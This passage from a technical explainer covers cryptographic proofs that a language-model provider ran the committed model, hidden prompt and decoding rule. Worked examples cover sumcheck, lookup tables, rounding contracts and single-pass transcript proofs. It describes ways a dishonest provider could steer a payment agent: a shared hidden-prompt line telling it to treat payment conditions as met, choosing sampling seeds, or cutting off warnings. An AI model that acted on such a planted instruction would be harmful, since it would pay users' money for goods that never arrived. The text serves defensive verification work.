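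Song's system tokenises each part separately so that no token crosses the border between two parts. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, often merge neighbouring characters. If the hidden prompt ended in "un" and the command began with "paid", the two might otherwise merge into a single token for "unpaid", and the user's own token would disappear. The system also allows only the template to add the special tokens that mark who is speaking, so a document that contains the same characters as ordinary text can't pass for an instruction from the provider.

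These rules guarantee only that the provider used the committed prompt. That prompt could contain the sentence "If a user attaches a condition to a payment, treat the condition as met." The agent would then pay for goods that never arrived, and every proof would still pass. Committing to the prompt stops the provider from secretly writing a special one for a single customer. But a prompt shared by all customers can still treat them differently, for example with an instruction that applies only to invoices from Acme.

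The simplest remedy is to publish the prompt, so that anyone can read it and object to it. The provider must also show that the published text is the one it committed to. Song's system hashes the prompt together with the secret sampling key, so the provider can't release everything that was hashed and would have to add a proof that the text matches the commitment. Some providers will refuse to publish because their prompts contain business rules or describe safeguards that attackers would like to study.

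A provider that wants to keep its prompt secret can show it to an auditor instead of publishing it. The auditor reads the prompt, checks it against the commitment and signs a statement that names the commitment. Users then depend on the auditor's competence and independence, and the statement stops applying after any change to the prompt.

The provider can also prove a property of the prompt without showing the prompt to anyone. A program can check that it contains fewer than 2,000 tokens, that it doesn't name any payee, or that it differs from an earlier version only in the date. The program can't determine whether the prompt tells the model to disregard the user, because such an instruction can be worded in countless ways, and some, like the sentence about conditions above, contain no word that a filter would flag.

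Combining the last two remedies seems most practical for an agent that handles money. An auditor judges the meaning of the prompt once, and the provider then proves that later versions differ only in fields the auditor has approved, such as the date. If the provider publishes its prompt, users don't need to rely on a single auditor's judgement.

### What the model commitment covers

The simplest model commitment, which Wang describes, is a hash of the weights alone. But the same weights can produce different replies under different settings, so Song's commitment covers much more:

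| Part of the commitment | What the provider could change if it were missing |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | It could run a smaller or older model |
| Number format and permitted rounding error | It could round the weights more coarsely to save money |
| Tokeniser | The model could receive the command as different tokens |
| Templates and hidden prompt | It could insert new instructions before or after the command |
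| Decoding rule and sampling key | It could favour certain tokens or choose convenient random draws |
| Stopping rules | It could cut off a reply before an important warning |

The number format matters because proof systems treat rounding differently. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, fixes the result of every rounding, while the earlier zkLLM replaces some functions with approximations. Proofs from the two systems therefore support different claims even if the weights are the same. Song's system allows for the slight variation in rounding between the graphics chips that run commercial services. Its commitment contains an error limit for each type of operation, and the provider can't widen these limits later.

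A provider could cheat even when converting weights into integers, by choosing a multiplier that makes them less precise. Suppose the largest weight in one row of a matrix is 0.7, and the proof system multiplies the row by a power of two and rounds the results to whole numbers. Multiplying by 2¹² turns 0.7 into 2,867, and neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart. Multiplying by 2²² turns it into 2,936,013 and makes the steps about a thousand times finer. Song therefore requires the largest multiplier that keeps every number in the row below 2²². When the provider publishes the commitment, it also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it followed this rule and that the integers match the weights it actually runs.

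Providers change their prompts far more often than their weights. Song's commitment is a hash of several smaller commitments, with the weights in one part and the hidden prompt and sampling key in another. A new prompt changes the published value, but the provider can reuse the part for the weights, which is by far the largest. In the current version, the provider still has to repeat the setup proof after every such change.

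### Publishing the commitment and linking it to a tested model

All users have to compare their proofs with the same commitment. If a provider, or a router that supplied the commitment, privately gave one customer a commitment to a cheaper model, that customer would receive valid proofs for the wrong model indefinitely. The user's software should therefore get the commitment from a public list that nobody can secretly change. *Binding Agent ID* uses a blockchain where anyone can look up the commitment to an agent's program, which serves as the agent's identifier. The list also has to show when one commitment replaced another. Because Song's state anchors include the current commitment, users can see if a provider switches models in the middle of a conversation.

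Some published identifiers cover less than they appear to. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) identifies an agent by the hash of a document that lists its model, its tools and the data needed to check each of them. In the paper's example, a trading agent's document names the model "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", the web address of the service that runs it, and hashes of the programs that build requests and read replies. The hash covers the model's name but not its weights, so it would not change if the service ran another model under the same name. Grigor and colleagues assume that the service is honest and aim to detect tampering by the agent's operator.

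A commitment to the weights closes that gap, but it is only a string of characters, so the user still has to learn from someone else whether the committed model is any good. If the weights are open, anyone can download them, recompute the commitment and compare the results, provided the provider discloses any random values it mixed in.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) presented a method that lets a provider prove that a model with fixed weights reaches a stated score on a set of test questions, without revealing the weights. The proof rules out an invented score or a test run on a different, better model. It can't show that the questions were suitable or that the model hadn't already seen them in training.

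An independent evaluator can avoid some of these problems by choosing its own questions and keeping them secret until the test. It sends them through the ordinary service, checks the proof attached to each reply, and publishes a signed report that names the commitment. It doesn't need access to the weights. A user whose proof contains the same commitment knows that the evaluator tested the same model with the same hidden prompt. If the provider changes the prompt, the report no longer applies to the whole configuration, though the provider could prove that the weights are still the same. An agent that respected payment conditions under the old prompt may ignore them under the new one, so the evaluator would have to repeat at least those tests.

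## Turning a model's run into equations that can be checked

Commitments fix the weights, the settings and the command, but the provider still has to show that the reply follows from them. Most of the work in a run is matrix multiplication, which is usually too much for the user's device to repeat. Checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it, and proofs about language models rely on that difference.

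### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found that a verifier can check a claimed product C = AB with about 3n². The verifier picks a random vector r, computes Br, A(Br) and Cr, and checks whether the last two match. Each of these three matrix-vector products takes n² multiplications. For n = 4,096, computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking it takes about 50 million.

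Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), the verifier gets Br = (17, 23) and A(Br) = (63, 143), and Cr is also (63, 143). If a dishonest prover writes 51 instead of 50, Cr becomes (63, 145) and the verifier rejects. The test would miss this error only if the second entry of r were 0.

The same reasoning works for any wrong product. Once the verifier has picked all but one entry of r, at most one value of the remaining entry can hide a given error. If each entry has p possible values, a wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/p.

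Freivalds' test still requires the verifier to read all three matrices. In a language model, one of them contains the secret weights and the others contain intermediate values that the user never sees. With the sumcheck protocol, the verifier needs only one value from each matrix.

### The sumcheck protocol, worked through

Proof systems calculate in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. With p = 97, for example, 122 becomes 25 and −3 becomes 94. Division also works, with 1/4 equal to 73 because 4 × 73 = 292, which leaves a remainder of 1.

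Sumcheck lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over all combinations of zeros and ones. Take g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y in the field with p = 97. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so an honest prover claims that the sum is 9. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover adds up g over y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as a variable X, and sends the result, 7X + 1.
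2. The verifier inserts X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, which matches the claim.
3. The verifier picks a random challenge, 5. Since 7 × 5 + 1 = 36, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
4. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 10 + 16Y.
5. The verifier inserts Y = 0 and Y = 1 and gets 10 + 26 = 36, as required.
6. The verifier picks another random challenge, 7, and gets 10 + 16 × 7 = 122, which is 25 modulo 97.
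7. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 10 + 105 + 7 = 122, which is also 25, and accepts.

The verifier evaluated g at one point instead of four. With two variables this saves no work, but with 40 variables the sum has more than a trillion terms and the protocol needs only 40 rounds.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 10. The verifier would reject the honest message 7X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. So the prover sends 8X + 1, whose values are 1 and 9. At the challenge 5 this gives 41, but the true value is 36, so the prover has to defend another false claim. It sends 10 + 21Y, whose values 10 and 31 add up to 41. At the challenge 7 this gives 157, which is 60 modulo 97. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 25 and rejects because the two values differ.

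The verifier would have missed the lie if a challenge had been the value of X where the false line crosses the true one. The lines 8X + 1 and 7X + 1 cross only at X = 0, and any two different lines cross at most once. A cheating prover therefore has at most a 1/97 chance of escaping detection in each round, and at most 2/97 (about 2%) over both rounds. For n variables, messages of degree d and a field with |F| elements, the chance is at most nd/|F|.

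A 2% chance of successful cheating is far too high, especially when a hash function generates the challenges, because the prover can then keep trying on its own computer. *Sable* stores a model's values in a field of about 2.1 billion elements so that each value fits in one machine word. With 40 rounds and messages of degree 3, a cheating prover would have about a 1 in 18 million chance of success per attempt, and a computer could make that many attempts quickly. *Sable* therefore draws the challenges from a larger field built on the small one, with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which lowers the chance to about 2⁻¹¹⁷. Song found even a 128-bit field too small for FlashProve-Next's security target and used one with about 2¹⁹² elements.

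### Matrix products inside a layer

The polynomial g also represents the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (2, 6). Its values at the four combinations of zeros and ones are the matrix's entries, and no other polynomial of degree at most one in each variable has those values. Any matrix can be represented this way if its row and column numbers are written in binary. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 12 variables for the row and 12 for the column.

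The value of this polynomial at a random point mixes all the entries. For the small matrix,

g(5, 7) = 24 × 0 − 28 × 1 − 30 × 2 + 35 × 6 = 122.

A change to any entry would alter this result. Such a value therefore does the same job as the product Cr in Freivalds' test.

Let Ã, B̃ and C̃ be the polynomials for the matrices in C = AB. At a random row point r and column point s,

C̃(r, s) = Σₖ Ã(r, k) B̃(k, s),

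where k runs over all the inner positions in binary. The prover states the value on the left, and sumcheck reduces the sum on the right to one value of Ã and one of B̃. If B contains weights, the prover supplies the value of B̃ with a proof that it agrees with the model commitment. The value of Ã concerns the layer's input, which is the output of an earlier operation, so the prover justifies it with a proof about that operation. In *Sable*, these claims pass backwards through the whole model until they reach the command's tokens and the committed table of token vectors.

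The prover has already multiplied the matrices to produce the reply. The sumcheck adds work proportional to the number of entries in A and B, which is much less work than the multiplication.

Yunxiao Wang uses a related method in ZK-DeepSeek, with powers of a single random number z instead of a random vector. If X has a rows and n columns and W has n rows and b columns, then Y = XW satisfies

Σᵢ,ⱼ z^(ib+j) Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ z^(ib) Xᵢₖ)(Σⱼ z^j Wₖⱼ).

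A wrong Y satisfies this equation for very few values of z. The number of constraints, the small equations that the proof system checks, falls from the order of anb to an + nb. For 1,000 tokens and a 4,000 × 4,000 weight matrix, it falls from 16 billion to 20 million. Wang's proof must also show that X is the output of the preceding step and that W matches the committed hash. Otherwise the provider could use the wrong matrices and still prove that it multiplied them correctly.

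### Lookup tables for everything else

A finite field has no exponential function, and its numbers wrap around, so they have no natural order. A transformer layer needs exponentials, comparisons and similar operations for softmax, the activation function (the fixed curve in the feed-forward step) and normalisation, which rescales the numbers between steps. Most proof systems handle these operations with lookup arguments, in which the designer publishes a table of permitted input and output pairs and the prover shows that every pair used in the run appears in the table.

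*Sable* uses a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the run used the values 4, 4 and 9. The prover commits to those values and to how often each table entry occurs: 0, 2 and 1 times. The verifier then picks a random Z, and the prover shows that

1/(Z−4) + 1/(Z−4) + 1/(Z−9) = 0/(Z−1) + 2/(Z−4) + 1/(Z−9).

If the run had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z−5). No choice of counts could reproduce that term on the right, so the two sides would differ for almost every Z. To look up a pair, the prover first combines the input a and the output b into the single number a + βb, where β is also random.

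The counts are only correct modulo the size of the field. In the field with p = 97, a prover could use the false value 5 exactly 97 times, and the terms would add up to 97/(Z−5), which is zero. *Sable* guards against this by splitting the lookups into groups of at most about 1.07 billion. The split is necessary because a run of 16,384 tokens involves about 700 billion lookups, far more than the 2.1 billion elements of its field.

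For softmax, *Sable* proceeds in three steps:

1. The prover names the largest attention score in each row and proves that it is one of the row's scores.
2. For each score, it looks up the exponential of the score's distance below the largest. The table has no entries for negative distances, so the lookup fails if any score exceeds the supposed maximum.
3. It uses the exponentials as weights to blend the tokens' vectors, then multiplies the result by the reciprocal of their sum, which comes from another table.

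Tables introduce small errors because they cover only a limited number of inputs. Zhaohui Wang measured these errors for NanoZK, whose tables each have 65,536 entries. The table for GELU, a common activation function, was off by 0.026% on average. In a 12-layer model, the overall error grew from 0.00005 when one layer used the tables to 0.00014 when all 12 did. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.0001. The tables are therefore a minor source of error, at least in models of up to 1.1 billion weights, the largest in these accuracy tests.

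Some functions don't need a table of results because the prover can supply the answer and prove that it is correct. For normalisation, Yunxiao Wang has the prover supply R, the square root of a number N rounded down to a whole number, and prove that R² ≤ N < (R + 1)². If N is 251, only R = 15 works, because 15² = 225 and 16² = 256.

Rounding works in a similar way. To divide 51 by 4 and round to the nearest whole number, the prover supplies c = 13 and shows that 51 + 2 − 4c, which is 1, lies between 0 and 3. The expression would be 5 with c = 12 and −3 with c = 14, so neither passes. But in the field with p = 97, c = 37 also passes, because 53 − 148 = −95, which is 2 modulo 97. The prover could therefore report 37 as the answer to 51 divided by 4. A second lookup that limits c to numbers from 0 to 24 prevents this.

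Real systems face the same danger with larger numbers. In *Sable*, when a sum of squares equals 130,050, multiplying it by 2¹⁴ gives a product that exceeds the field's prime by 32,767. Without an extra limit on the sum, a prover could use 32,767 in place of the product and normalise the whole row incorrectly. Every rounding step in the system therefore has limits that keep both sides of its equation below the prime.

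### Linking the layers

Correct proofs for individual layers are not enough, because a provider could prove each layer on a different input. It might, for example, take the vectors for the last layer from an old reply. Zhaohui Wang's NanoZK prevents this with a chain of commitments. If B_ℓ is a commitment to the vectors that leave layer ℓ, the chain value is

c_ℓ = H(c_{ℓ−1} ∥ B_ℓ ∥ ℓ),

where H is SHA-256. The proof for layer ℓ shows that the layer turns the vectors behind the previous commitment into those behind B_ℓ. It also shows that the layer's weights belong to the model commitment. The verifier checks that each layer's output value is the next layer's input value.

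NanoZK computes the hashes outside the layer proofs because each SHA-256 hash inside a proof would add about 25,000 constraints. Once the run has produced all the vectors, separate machines can prove the layers at the same time. *Sable* doesn't need a chain of hashes because its claims already pass from each layer to the one before it.

### Why served models round differently

All these methods require exact arithmetic, but providers mostly run models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Because results are rounded to fit, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, a number has eight significant binary digits, so the only whole numbers available between 256 and 512 are even. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the computer adds the two ones first, it gets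 256 + 2 = 258.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces how the order of additions varies. The chip fixes part of the order. The matrix units of Nvidia's A100 add eight products at a time to a running total and cut off the digits that don't fit, while other generations group the products differently. The software determines the rest, and it often switches routines when the matrices change shape.

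Providers process several users' requests together to save money, which changes the shape of the matrices the model multiplies. The number of other requests can therefore slightly change the scores for a user's next token, although the content of those requests had no effect in any of Cankaya's experiments. Switching between major versions of Nvidia's software changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

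Such differences usually leave the reply unchanged. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from different text. A prover that repeats the run in exact arithmetic may therefore produce a different reply from the one the user received.

A mismatch in rounding can also make a proof's conclusion false. *Azkaban* (Baluta et al., 2026) identified this problem in earlier zero-knowledge protocols for certifying properties of neural networks, such as fairness. The methods underlying these protocols usually treat the network as a calculation with real numbers, so their conclusions may not hold for the network that runs, which rounds its values.

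### Proving an integer version of the model

The mismatch disappears if the provider runs the model on integers, because integer sums are the same in any order. This conversion is a form of quantisation, which replaces the model's numbers with less precise ones. In *Sable*, each weight becomes an integer from −127 to 127 and shares a power-of-two scale with others in its column. The inputs to each matrix product become integers in the same range, with one scale per row. A sum contains at most 32,768 products, so it stays below 2²⁹ and cannot wrap around. The software applies the scales only after the sum is complete.

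The conversion changes the model's behaviour. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top-scoring token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. If the positions were independent, about one reply in 20 would match the original for its first 20 tokens. *Sable* attributes about a third of the perplexity gap to storing attention's query and key matrices in 8 bits.

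An integer version of a model can choose a different token from the original without choosing a worse one. Integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models, made with a better choice of scales, scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, also uses an integer model, whose top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

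If the provider serves the integer model, a valid proof means that the served model and the proved model are identical to the last bit. This is the strongest claim of the three approaches, but the integer model differs slightly from the original. Test results for the original do not automatically apply to it, so an evaluator has to test the integer version. If an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, the model has no defined output and an honest provider cannot produce a proof.

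The claim fails if the provider serves the original model but proves only the integer version, because the proof then covers a model that did not write the reply. Whenever the two models choose different tokens, the provider has no valid proof of the reply it sent. Song points out that such failures also leak information, because they depend on values hidden inside the model. Even if only one honest reply in a million failed, an attacker who sent about a million requests could learn something about those values.

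### Reproducing the rounding bit for bit

Cankaya's approach leaves the served model as it is and repeats its rounding exactly. This is possible because a graphics chip usually rounds in the same way every time under the same conditions. In tests with two widely used programs for running models, repeated runs gave identical results whenever five things stayed the same:

- the chip model
- the weights in the number format actually used
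- the way the work was divided between chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

The only truly unpredictable results came from software for certain integer-compressed models. In that software, parallel parts of the chip added numbers to the same total in whatever order they finished.

The verifier doesn't need the same chip that ran the model. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. Some of the chips' circuits approximate exponentials and square roots in undocumented ways, so Cankaya recorded their outputs, including a 4-gigabyte table of every possible result for one exponential instruction. For the attention block of Qwen3-4B, with 4,000 tokens, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It also reproduced the feed-forward block's results from four chip models.

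The program covers only Nvidia chips and doesn't support models with expert layers, which use only some of their weights for each token. It also lacks a few proprietary Nvidia routines for short texts. Providers could avoid recording batch sizes by using software whose results don't depend on them. Cankaya cites a slowdown of about 20% for one such set of routines, though DeepSeek-V4's developers report minimal overhead for theirs.

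An exact match supports the claim that the model as served, with these weights and on this type of chip and software, produced this output. The method does not need an integer substitute or an error margin. But the verifier has to repeat the calculation, so it needs the weights and the full input, including any hidden prompt. This suits an auditor with access to both, but not a customer of a closed model.

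In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could follow the same steps and keep the weights secret. The prover would then have to prove every rounding the chip performs. For a sum of 4,096 products, an A100 rounds its running total 512 times, while *Sable* rounds only once. The claim would be just as exact, but the proof would be much larger.

### Accepting native results within proved limits

Song lets the provider keep its floating-point model and proves that each checked result lies close enough to the exact one. Song calls the error limits in the model commitment a "rounding contract". Each entry in a matrix product is a sum a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ, and its limit has the form

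γ(|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|) + η,

where γ depends on the number format and the number of successive additions, and η allows for numbers too small to represent.

Song's limit on rounding error grows with the sizes of the numbers added. Suppose a computer adds 1,000, 0.5 and −1,000 in bf16. It rounds 1,000.5 to 1,000 and ends with 0, although the exact answer is 0.5. A tolerance of 10% of the exact answer would reject this honest result. Under Song's limit, the sizes of the numbers add up to 2,000.5. One bf16 rounding has a relative error of at most 1/256, and allowing that fraction of the total gives a limit of about 7.8. When no large numbers cancel out, the limit stays small compared with the result.

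The serving software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product. For every block that the proof checks, the prover calculates the exact result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is within the error limit. Starting again from recorded values at each block stops the permitted errors from accumulating. When Song tested a version that checked only once per layer, the typical limit for Qwen3-0.6B was about 7 × 10⁸⁷ times as large as the change the layer makes to its input, so almost any output would pass.

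Song tested whether the limits rejected honest runs. None of 392,928 blocks from Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B exceeded its limit, nor did any of 1,846,272 blocks from five models on newer Nvidia chips. If blocks fail independently, the larger test is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 600,000 per block. Song's target is less than one failure in a million per reply, even for prompts designed to cause one. These tests are too small to confirm that rate, so the guarantee relies on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the provider's software follows the contract.

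That assumption failed under a default setting of PyTorch, the software library used in the tests. The setting allows some partial sums in bf16 rather than a more precise 32-bit format. With Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of 3,024 results from the affected operations exceeded their limits, by a factor of up to 31. The verifier would have rejected proofs from an honest provider that left the setting on. Turning the setting off and computing the token scores in 32 bits slowed the service by 1% to 3%.

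The limits separated honest runs from several forms of cheating by a wide margin. In the first test, errors in honest runs never exceeded 99.4% of the limit. The largest errors in the blocks that failed were typically more than 1,000 times the limit when Song substituted a smaller model, and 55 to 312 times the limit when the weights were rounded to 8 bits. That result is empirical, since no theorem guarantees that the check can distinguish one number format from the next.

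The tolerance does let a provider skip some computation in long texts, where many earlier tokens contribute so little to attention that leaving them out changes the result by less than the permitted rounding. With the tokens to ignore identified in advance, Song could skip 12% to 15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 52% to 55% at 32,768. Recording one more value for each attention calculation reduced the share at 32,768 tokens to between 33% and 37%. A real provider could probably skip less, because it would have to guess which tokens mattered.

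Accepting a range of results weakens the claim about the served model. A valid proof ties the run to the committed model only within the rounding limits, so other replies could also have passed. If the model is almost evenly split between paying invoice 4417 and declining, the provider could choose either. Song estimates that this freedom adds less than one percentage point to the chance of steering the model to a particular token, given 32-bit token scores and ordinary sampling settings. With bf16 scores the margin would be 30 to 100 times as large, so the contract requires 32-bit scores.

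## Proving that the committed model produced the whole reply

Linked layer proofs connect the vectors that enter a model's first layer to those that leave its last. A user sends and receives text, so a proof of the whole reply must run from the command's tokens to the reply's tokens. It must also show how the model selected each token and why the reply stopped where it did.

### What the proof has to include

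Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, which presents a proof system for AI agents, point out that earlier systems prove only the layers' calculations for a single pass. zkAgent covers everything from the first table lookup to the decoding rule. Each missing stage would give a dishonest provider something to change:

| Stage | What the prover has to show | What the provider could do without this check |
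|---|---|---|
| Token lookup | Each token's vector comes from the right row of the committed table | Give the model the vectors of a different command |
| Positions | Each vector carries the right position | Reorder the words, so that "Acme owes Bolt" becomes "Bolt owes Acme" |
| Layers | Every layer ran, in order, with the committed weights | Skip layers or use a smaller model's |
| Vocabulary scores | The scores follow from the last layer's output | Raise the score of any token it likes |
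| Decoding rule | The rule selects this token from these scores | Choose a token that the model scored low |
| Feedback | The selected token is the input at the next position | Show the user one token and continue from another |
| Stopping rule | The reply ends where the committed rule ends it | Cut off a warning |

Splitting the command into tokens usually needs no proof, because the user's software can run the public tokeniser itself. The prover can then use a lookup argument to show that each token's vector comes from the committed table. To encode token positions, GPT-2 adds a vector from a second table, while DeepSeek-V3 rotates parts of the vectors by fixed angles. In ZK-DeepSeek, Yunxiao Wang stores the coefficients for these rotations as integers so that the proof can use them.

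The proof must also cover the stopping rule, which designers can easily forget because every token of a shortened reply is genuine. Suppose the model writes "Payment sent. Half the goods are missing." and the provider delivers only "Payment sent." A proof that checks only the delivered tokens would pass. A model normally ends a reply with a special end token, so the proof must show that the last token is the end token or that the reply reached the committed length limit. The shortened reply fails this check because the model produced "Half" after "sent." instead of the end token.

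### Proving how the model selected a token

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, selects the token with the highest score. The prover can prove this selection with the same method it uses for the largest attention score in softmax. It subtracts every token's score from the selected token's score and shows that each difference appears in a table that contains no negative numbers.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with scores of 12, 9, 15 and 4, and the proof system does arithmetic modulo p = 97. If all scores lie between 0 and 48, the table needs only the numbers from 0 to 48. Subtracting each score from the third token's score of 15 gives 3, 6, 0 and 11, which are all in the table. If the provider claimed that the first token had the highest score, one difference would be 12 − 15 = −3. Modulo 97, −3 is 94, which is not in the table, so the proof would fail.

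When two tokens tie for the highest score, both pass this test, so the committed rule has to break ties, for example by choosing the token with the lower number. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a reply of 500 tokens needs about 25 million comparisons, while the model's layers perform more than 50 billion multiplications for the same reply.

Random sampling seems harder to prove because several tokens could be legitimate results. Once the seed is fixed, however, only one token is correct at each position. A proof can establish this token in four steps:

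1. The prover hashes the seed and the position number to get a random number u, here between 0 and 99.
2. It converts the scores into positive whole-number weights with a table of exponentials.
3. It lines up the tokens in a fixed order and gives each one an interval as long as its weight.
4. It shows that u, scaled to the total length, falls within the selected token's interval.

For example, let the possible next tokens be "pay", "decline" and "ask", with weights of 5, 3 and 2. On a line of length 10, "pay" occupies the stretch from 0 to 5, "decline" from 5 to 8 and "ask" from 8 to 10. If u is 63, the matching point is 6.3, so the correct token is "decline". To avoid fractions, the prover shows that

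5 × 100 ≤ 63 × 10 < 8 × 100.

The provider cannot prove that the model selected "pay", because 630 is not less than 500. Real systems use a much larger range for u, since a range of 100 would distort small probabilities.

Many services discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. One common rule keeps the smallest group of top-scoring tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. The prover can state the lowest score in the group and prove that the probabilities of all tokens with at least that score total 90% or more, and that the total falls below 90% if only tokens with higher scores are counted.

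If the seed is public, the user's software can compute u, and the prover can leave the hash out of the proof. Song's FlashProve-Next includes a secret sampling key in the calculation, so its users can't compute u and need a proof that the provider derived it correctly.

The provider must not be able to choose the seed. If the model gives "pay" a probability of 5%, a provider that tries 20 seeds has a 64% chance of finding one that produces "pay". It could then produce a valid proof, because every step follows from that seed. A nonce from the user prevents this only if the provider committed to everything else that determines the draw before receiving the nonce.

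### Why one pass can cover the whole reply

While the model writes a reply, the software stores the key and value vectors (the rows of K and V in the attention formula) of earlier tokens, so each run processes only the newest token. A proof can't take these stored vectors as given, because the provider could have invented them. But if the prover makes a separate proof for each token and starts from the first token every time, it repeats almost all its work.

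With an input of n tokens and a reply of k tokens, the separate proofs process

n + (n + 1) + … + (n + k − 1) = kn + k(k − 1)/2

positions. If n and k are both 500, the total is 374,750, although the text contains only 1,000 tokens.

The causal mask makes this repetition unnecessary. In the attention step, it gives every later token a share of zero, so each position uses only itself and the tokens before it. Adding text at the end therefore leaves all earlier vectors unchanged. The prover can run the model once on the finished text and get the scores from every step of writing the reply. In the example above, this run processes 999 positions, because nothing has to be predicted from the last token.

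Wang and colleagues call this method one-shot transcript proving. To see how it works, take the three-token input "Goods", "received", "?" and the four-token reply "Not", "yet", ".", and the end token. During generation, the model reads three tokens to produce "Not", four to produce "yet", five to produce the full stop and six to produce the end token. Four separate proofs would process 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18 positions. A single pass covers the same reply with six:

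| Position | Token | Tokens it can draw on | What the proof checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goods | 1 | No prediction, because the user wrote the next token |
| 2 | received | 1–2 | No prediction, for the same reason |
| 3 | ? | 1–3 | The decoding rule selects "Not" |
| 4 | Not | 1–4 | The decoding rule selects "yet" |
| 5 | yet | 1–5 | The decoding rule selects "." |
| 6 | . | 1–6 | The decoding rule selects the end token |

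Putting the reply into the model to prove that the model wrote it is not circular, because each check relies only on the tokens before the one being checked. Position 3 draws only on the user's three tokens, so the check there establishes "Not" without relying on the rest of the reply. Position 4 draws on those three tokens and "Not", so the next check establishes "yet", and so on to the end. If the provider replaced "Not" with "Already", the check at position 3 would fail, even if every later token followed naturally from "Already".

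The proof has to cover the causal attention mask. Otherwise, a provider could let position 3 attend to "Already" at position 4, and a model that has access to the next token may well predict it.

Rounding can also undermine the method. Suppose the software converts numbers to integers from −127 to 127 and sets the scale by the largest number in the whole text. If that number is 1, a value of 0.30 becomes 38, which stands for about 0.299. If a later token contains the number 10, the scale becomes coarser, and 0.30 becomes 4, which stands for about 0.315. The later token has changed the value at an earlier position despite the mask, so the single pass no longer matches the original runs. zkAgent avoids this by deriving its scales from the weights rather than the input. It also designs the conversion so that an honest provider can produce a proof for any input.

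An agent's transcript also contains tool results. The prover treats them like the user's tokens, feeding them into the model without checking that the model predicted them. (zkAgent proves their origin separately.) The three runs for invoice 4417 can therefore share one pass, as long as each run only adds text to the previous one. If the app shortens the conversation between two runs, the model's input changes and the prover needs another pass.

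Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, where proving was 767 times faster than with zkGPT, an earlier system. The test doesn't show how well the method handles current models such as DeepSeek-V3, which is thousands of times larger than GPT-2.

### Earlier designs and how they divide the work

The first systems for language models focused on proving the layers efficiently. zkLLM (2024) introduced a lookup method called tlookup and a specialised proof for attention. In NanoZK's comparison of earlier systems, Zhaohui Wang lists zkLLM's tables as covering softmax and GELU at 8-bit precision. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a non-interactive system that also covers normalisation. It uses the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which starts from a claim about a calculation's output and uses sumcheck to reduce it step by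 step to a claim about the input.

According to zkAgent, neither system covers decoding or a long reply. Such a proof would show a user that the layers produced certain values, but the user would have to trust the provider about which token followed from them.

#### NanoZK's separate layer proofs

Proving a whole model at once takes a lot of memory because the prover has to hold the equations for every layer. NanoZK divides a model with L layers into L + 2 parts: the token lookup, each of the layers, and the final step that computes the vocabulary scores. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so it is divided into 14 parts. Separate machines can prove the parts, so each machine needs memory for only one.

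NanoZK's chain of hashes ends with the vocabulary scores, so the design doesn't prove which token the provider selected. A user who received the scores could do greedy decoding themselves. But the provider would then have to send 50,257 scores for every token GPT-2 generates, which would reveal much more about its model than the text does. It would be better to add a proof of the decoding step to the end of the chain.

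NanoZK shows how to link layers securely, but its tests do not yet include a full language model. The largest complete layer that Zhaohui Wang proved had vectors of 128 numbers. With 256 numbers, the combined proof for a layer no longer fit in the test computer's 64 gigabytes of memory. GPT-2 Small uses vectors of 768 numbers, and the results for that size are projections.

#### ZK-DeepSeek's recursive proofs

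With NanoZK, the verifier has to check a proof for every layer. ZK-DeepSeek reduces this to a single check through recursion, in which the prover proves that it has verified other proofs. If P₁ and P₂ are proofs for two parts of a calculation, the prover makes a new proof that P₁ and P₂ both pass. The verifier then needs only the new proof.

Yunxiao Wang applies this to each product of an input matrix X and a weight matrix W as follows:

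1. The prover cuts the rows of X and the columns of W into short segments.
2. It makes a small proof for each segment. The proofs for W also contain hashes that tie the segments to the model commitment.
3. It pairs each proof for X with the matching proof for W.
4. It merges the paired proofs two at a time until only one is left.

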